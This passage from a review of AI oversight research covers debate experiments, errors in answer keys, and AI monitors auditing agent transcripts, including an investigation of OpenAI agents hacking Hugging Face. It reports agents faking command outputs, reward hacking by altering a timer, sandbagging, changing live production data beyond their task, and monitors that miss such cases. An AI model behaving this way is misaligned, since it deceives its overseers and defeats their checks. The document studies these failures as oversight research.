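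Carro, Mester and colleagues measured participants' starting opinions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

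The researchers collected 507 human judgments under five conditions, so each result comes from far fewer people. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| Protocol | Participant's general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
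|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 38% | 34% |

Debate seems to have helped people with false beliefs the most, though neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself. Even after the debate, people who started with a false belief were wrong more often than right.

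Counting the people who changed their minds is more revealing. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one. People changed their answers more often after consultancy, but they were about as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Their average confidence still rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

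So debate moved people towards the truth, but only a little. With 92 people, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the range includes the 50% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time after debates about stories.

The lack of checkable evidence may explain much of the difference. In one debate about supersonic aircraft, one side stated that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use. Neither side had a hidden text to quote, and participants were told not to look anything up, so they had to choose between two bare assertions. Khan and colleagues' model judge also did worst when it was given arguments without quotes.

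Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people who had read a debate a question about a different point on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance for a group of that size. The benefit of debate therefore may not carry over to related questions, although the researchers take the result as a sign that it does. Combining judges looks more promising. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

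### Model judges that already know the answers

Results for model judges were more varied than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Scores for three other commercial models changed by three points or less. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

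Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, and the commercial models probably had most of these facts from their training. Valentine had also suggested that debate mostly harms judges who would do well alone. If debates corrected and misled every judge at the same rates as they did people in this experiment, they would lower the accuracy of any judge who was already right more than 77% of the time. All five commercial models started above 84%. GPT-5.2 improved anyway, so the rates must differ between judges.

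The researchers also tried instructing models to hold the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from their assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction or failing to respond to good arguments.

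### Three reasons for calling the task representative

Carro and colleagues argue that their set-up represents the situations scalable oversight is meant for, pointing out that the task is hard for its judges, especially those with no expertise in the subject. This is true, but most of the questions are hard only for someone who can't look up the answer. Anyone with a search engine could quickly find out whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy. Supervisors will have the most trouble with questions that a search doesn't settle. The researchers acknowledge that their questions are simple in structure and require few steps of reasoning.

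They add that the task meets the usual requirements of an oversight experiment, because they can verify the judges' accuracy and measure their prior beliefs. Having an answer key makes an experiment possible but doesn't make the task resemble real supervision. Measuring prior beliefs does improve on the story experiments, though, since supervisors will often have opinions of their own.

Their remaining reason is that the gap between debaters and judges comes from more than a hidden text. The human judges weren't experts, the debater had higher benchmark scores than the model judges, and the answers people gave before the debate confirmed that they knew little about the topics. This is a better argument, because a person reading Claude's account of quantum computing is probably behind in skill as well as knowledge. But the researchers didn't report how often the debater itself could answer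 correctly, and they concede that the gap was narrow for commercial model judges. People mainly lacked a fact, so the task is closer to answering questions about a hidden story than it first appears, but without the verified quotes.

### COVID-19 and climate change

Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people have strong opinions about, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, about which many people do. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged whether 121 claims about the disease were true or false, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued each side over three rounds, and judges could ask it questions.

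| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy in accuracy was larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points, which could be chance). Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream believers less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream believers kept that answer 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. The difference between the groups is uncertain, since a test of whether beliefs changed the effect of the protocol gave *p* = 0.13.

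The two groups also disagreed less than their labels suggest, since sceptics were right about as often as mainstream believers before getting any help. Someone's general view of masks evidently doesn't predict whether they know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, by contrast, people with true general beliefs started at 62% and those with false ones at 20%. The COVID-19 experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome false beliefs.

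Judges who were wrong and less than 40% confident switched to the right answer after 62% of debates, but those who were wrong and more than 70% confident switched after only 33%. Confident judges who were right gave up their answer less often after debates (13%) than after consultancies (27%).

Even so, judges were too sure of themselves. The Brier score is the average squared error of someone's stated probabilities, so lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

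A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy, which is again a weak baseline, by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4.

Both advisers in the COVID-19 experiment had relevant sources to cite, much as the experts in the GPQA comparison had a specialist's explanation. Nobody had to search thousands of papers and decide which to trust. The experiment compared protocols, not sources, so we can't learn from it what happens when one side cites a weak study and the other a strong one.

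### Judges who trust the AI system

Judges may have opinions about the AI system as well as about the claim. In ordinary use, people know that a good model is usually right, which could make them less likely to notice when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions about medicine, law and Lojban, so only part of their evidence concerns science. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three-quarters of the questions.

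In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after chatting with the model. They were right 71% of the time, which is worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answers. Half had also read arguments for both options before the chat. This group's overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with model judges, which caught more of the expert's mistakes in open debate than in open consultancy.

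The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each and then spending about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Specialists later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have been useful.

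Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in an answer may come to trust a false one as well.

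That is plausible, but GPT-4 may instead have been wrong mostly on questions where the easiest sources to find are misleading, and those sources would mislead people whatever they had read beforehand. A better test would show half the participants a right answer and half a wrong answer to the same question, then compare the conclusions they reached after doing research. The closest thing in the study is a group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time, although two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who did see the answers.

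Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. In the part that used MMLU exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. People may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. But if this explanation is correct, the advantage came from people knowing answers that the chatbot got wrong, and it will shrink as models answer more questions correctly.

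This problem could directly affect safety evaluations. People assessing whether a powerful model is trustworthy will usually know its claims about itself and have seen it be right about many other things. A judge in a hidden-story debate has no such history with the debaters, and knows that one of them is defending a false answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on the answer keys. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked the pairs, and a well-informed judge could lose points on at least two of them. They count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but a judge who takes "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney would have good reason to choose the alternative. They count it as false that the United States funded research on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and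 then gave up on them, but the government funded the development of one until Congress cut off the money in 1971.

The COVID-19 labels are more reliable, because specialists had checked the claims against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues also screened out claims that were likely to go out of date, just as the story experiments filtered out ambiguous questions. This makes the labels less likely to be wrong, but anyone judging new research has to deal with claims that may go out of date.

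Specialists can be wrong even about problems they set themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. Each has an answer that is easy to verify but very hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. When the researchers first marked the work of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they thought it had made several mistakes. They then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and in every one of those cases the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

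Published benchmarks can contain many errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that a review found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter. After corrections, one model's score rose from 61% to 87%. The same project examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which a model had lost marks. It attributed 86 of these failures to the benchmark and eight to the model. Jiang and colleagues used questions from that exam in the debates where GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance. Their questions weren't limited to physics, but faulty reference answers may explain part of that result.

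If the errors in a key are unrelated to what judges find difficult, the damage is limited. Suppose each question has two options and the key is wrong on a proportion *q* of them. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*q* + (1 − 2*q*) × *a*

If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The better judge's lead shrinks from 30 points to 24. The share of the performance gap recovered doesn't change, because every accuracy in that formula moves the same fraction of the way towards 50%.

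Errors in scientific answer keys will often be mistakes that most people in the field share, and a judge who knows a little about the subject may share them too. For example, the key to 100 questions might repeat a textbook's mistakes on 20 of them.

| Judge | Agrees with the key on the 80 sound questions | Agrees with the key on the 20 faulty ones | Score | Really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48 | 16 | 64% | 52% |
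| After a debate | 68 | 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Copies the textbook | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how badly such a key could mislead researchers. Debate improves the judge's accuracy by 33 points, but when answers are scored against the key, the improvement appears to be 7. The judge who copies the textbook gets a perfect score but is less accurate than the judge who heard the debate. On the 20 faulty questions, the debater whom the experimenter calls dishonest is defending the truth. When the judge correctly sides with that debater, a researcher using the agent score difference would conclude that lying helps a debater win. If a developer used the key to reward experts in training, the experts would learn to repeat the textbook's mistakes.

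Errors in the key matter more as the experts improve, because they account for a larger share of the experts' apparent errors. The usual remedy is to recheck the key wherever a strong model disagrees with it, as Chandra and colleagues did, but this misses any mistake that the model and the key share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so shared mistakes are possible, though they should be rare when answers are so hard to guess. For a test of debate, specialists could also re-mark a random sample of the verdicts that agree with the key, without knowing which protocol produced them. This would be expensive, since each question could take a specialist up to a day. For a claim about the long-term effects of a new drug, they might have to wait years for the trial that settles it.

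## Reading the records of AI agents

When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the evidence is usually already in its transcript, which records its actions, their results and often its written reasoning. This differs from a question about a new drug, where the evidence needed to settle it may not exist yet. But finding time to read the transcripts is hard, because even routine testing produces a great deal of text. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety evaluations, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. The best practical argument for testing oversight on long documents is that an overseer who will never get through the records is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story.

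### 1,300 transcripts in six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

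The stories in Michael and colleagues' debates were about 7,000 tokens long and take about 20 minutes each to read. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, which is probably an underestimate, reading them all once would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. They ran twelve "sweeps", each looking for one kind of behaviour. In each, the model went through every transcript in chunks the size of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the top-rated entries and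 a sample of the rest, then wrote reports for the investigators.

These reports and other analyses ran to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators again had more than they could read. They didn't have time to take in much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

### Checking the AI readers

The investigators could check some of the AI readers' work against known answers. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the AI readers estimated it from nearby moments when an agent had looked up the real time. To test these estimates, the investigators hid the known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the estimates are probably less accurate in long stretches without known times.

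The investigators also checked whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and probably identified who wrote six more. An earlier search of about 285 transcripts had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, so the earlier search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced.

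For most other claims, the investigators could only spot-check the AI readers' work, which was hard because short excerpts often made little sense without much more of the transcript. METR reports several errors that the investigators caught. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for tampering found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of commands, but missed others the investigators already knew about.

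The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader's summary did not make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. A second reader reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. METR also couldn't rule out that the AI readers were lying. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading.

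### An overseer who can open any page

The investigators could open any transcript they had been given, at any point. This made them more like Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had the whole story but little time, and who did better when shown relevant snippets. Investigators also need someone to show them where to look, but a snippet from a popular story is much easier to understand on its own than a line from an agent's transcript.

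Software can verify quotes from a transcript as easily as quotes from a story. In a story, though, events normally happened as the narrator says they did. A transcript is supposed to describe real events, but the agent under review wrote much of it. METR estimates that agents faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones. An exact-match check would mark a quote from a faked output as verified.

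Showing that something never happened is also hard. A quote can prove that a transcript mentions an event, but not that every transcript omits it. For example, the investigators found no case of an agent successfully editing its past records, but couldn't rule it out. An opponent can search the whole of a short story, but a search of a billion tokens may miss what it is looking for.

Before relying on a search that found nothing, an overseer needs to know how often such a search finds an event that is there. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the transcripts contain a certain kind of event. If a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If the search would find it half the time, the chance falls only to 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5).

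The investigators' task was also more open than choosing between two answers. They had seven questions to answer, including what the agents' key actions were and how their reasoning changed. They had to decide what to look for and notice when records were missing. The transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they had to ask OpenAI for more. There was no answer key, and OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

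### Transcripts with known answers

METR (2025) had already built a dataset called MALT to test how well AI monitors detect misbehaviour. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Some show reward hacking, which here means trying to get around a task's rules, and others show sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. When the researchers set the monitors to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

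*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate of false alarms, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. The harder the researchers tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they got. They conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case.

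For example, suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain reward hacking, and an auditor catches 87% of it with a 5% rate of false alarms.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With reward hacking | 100 | 87 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 582 |

Somebody then has to read 582 transcripts, of which 85% are harmless, and will still miss 13 cases. But the auditor's known error rates make it possible to work back from the total to the true share of transcripts with reward hacking:

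(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.82% − 5%) ÷ (87% − 5%) = 1%

This works only if the error rates are the same on the new transcripts. If the auditor flagged 4% of harmless transcripts instead of 5%, the formula would give an estimate below zero. AI audits are therefore better for measuring common misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour, even when nobody needs to identify each case.

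Some of the errors are surprising. In one MALT transcript, an agent that had to make a program run faster changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, produced a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and a statement that the agent had not tampered with timers.

The labels in MALT are fairly trustworthy, but the examples may be too easy. METR found no serious sandbagging in its existing transcripts, so it told models to sandbag and then had another model edit mentions of the instruction out of their reasoning. METR says the resulting examples are often obvious. Real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, and an overseer might have to compare many transcripts to notice it.

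Researchers can also plant misbehaviour in ordinary records. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), an AI agent inserted failures, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, into real coding sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures in 2,904 sessions, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production system and changed live data. The reference score was 8, but the model scores Apollo Research describes ranged from 2 to 7.

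Anthropic's models tended to make the same errors as each other, and so did OpenAI's. Averaging scores from different developers' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly. An investigation that relies mainly on one model, as the one at OpenAI did, can't benefit from this. But the reference scores also came from AI models, which had information identifying the failure. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, though a bias the models shared could still have affected the results.

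### Finding one fact and combining many

An AI reader may fail because it misses a passage or because it can't put several passages together. *SCOUT* (2026) describes leading models as nearly perfect at finding a single planted fact in a long text, but reports that models still fail on questions that require combining evidence from across a document.

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) measured what makes such questions hard. They gave four models 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured how much of the text was relevant, how scattered the relevant passages were, and how many sequential reasoning steps the question required. They defined scatter as the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last relevant passages. Two passages on the same page would score near zero, and passages at opposite ends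 of the text would score near one.

Scores fell sharply as texts got longer if the evidence was scattered, but stayed fairly stable if it was all in one place. At a given length, moving from the lower to the upper quartile on any one of the three measures lowered the expected score by only about one to two percentage points. Questions that were moderately high on all three measures were harder than those that were extreme on just one.

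A question about an agent's motives could easily be high on all three. The reader might have to connect a message on the first day with a command on the third and a remark in another agent's reasoning. The longest texts in this study were also far shorter than many transcripts from OpenAI. Qin and colleagues note that current models take in at most about a million tokens at once, so none could read the longest transcripts in a single pass.

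*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested something closer to proving absence. It gave models a list of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for either one sequence that met certain conditions or every such sequence. The list contained only one, so the right answer was the same in both versions, but most models were much less accurate when asked for every sequence, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Searching for random words is artificial, but a reader must also rule out the rest of the text when an investigator asks whether anything else happened.

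A model's performance on short records may not predict its performance on long ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted this.

### A closer test

The hidden-story test resembles this work in some important ways. Its judges decide without reading everything, and they rely on evidence chosen by experts who might mislead them.

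A closer test would use collections of real agent transcripts, each collection too long for the judge or any single AI reader to read in full. The judge could open any passage but would have only an hour or so. Experimenters would plant some events, spread a few of them over several transcripts, and leave some collections untouched so that "nothing happened" was sometimes the right answer. They would ask an open question, such as whether any agent had broken its instructions. They could count the planted events the judge found and the false accusations the judge made. The planted events would also help show how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

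Researchers could use such a test to compare a debate between two AI readers with a single reader's report. A debate might be useful if one reader earned points for finding events that the other had missed. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) warns that results on questions about fixed documents don't directly show how models will perform as agents. The AI readers in the test should therefore be able to search, take notes and choose what to read next, as the AI readers at OpenAI did.

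Planted events may be easier to notice than real ones, and an experimenter can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes getting answers by running experiments on the model under review. To find out whether a model sandbags, for example, a program could give it the same tasks with and without a notice that it was being tested, then compare the quality of its work. The comparison would give the answer, so nobody would need to label transcripts. So far this is a research plan, and it requires access to the model. OpenAI's investigators couldn't have used it on the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.
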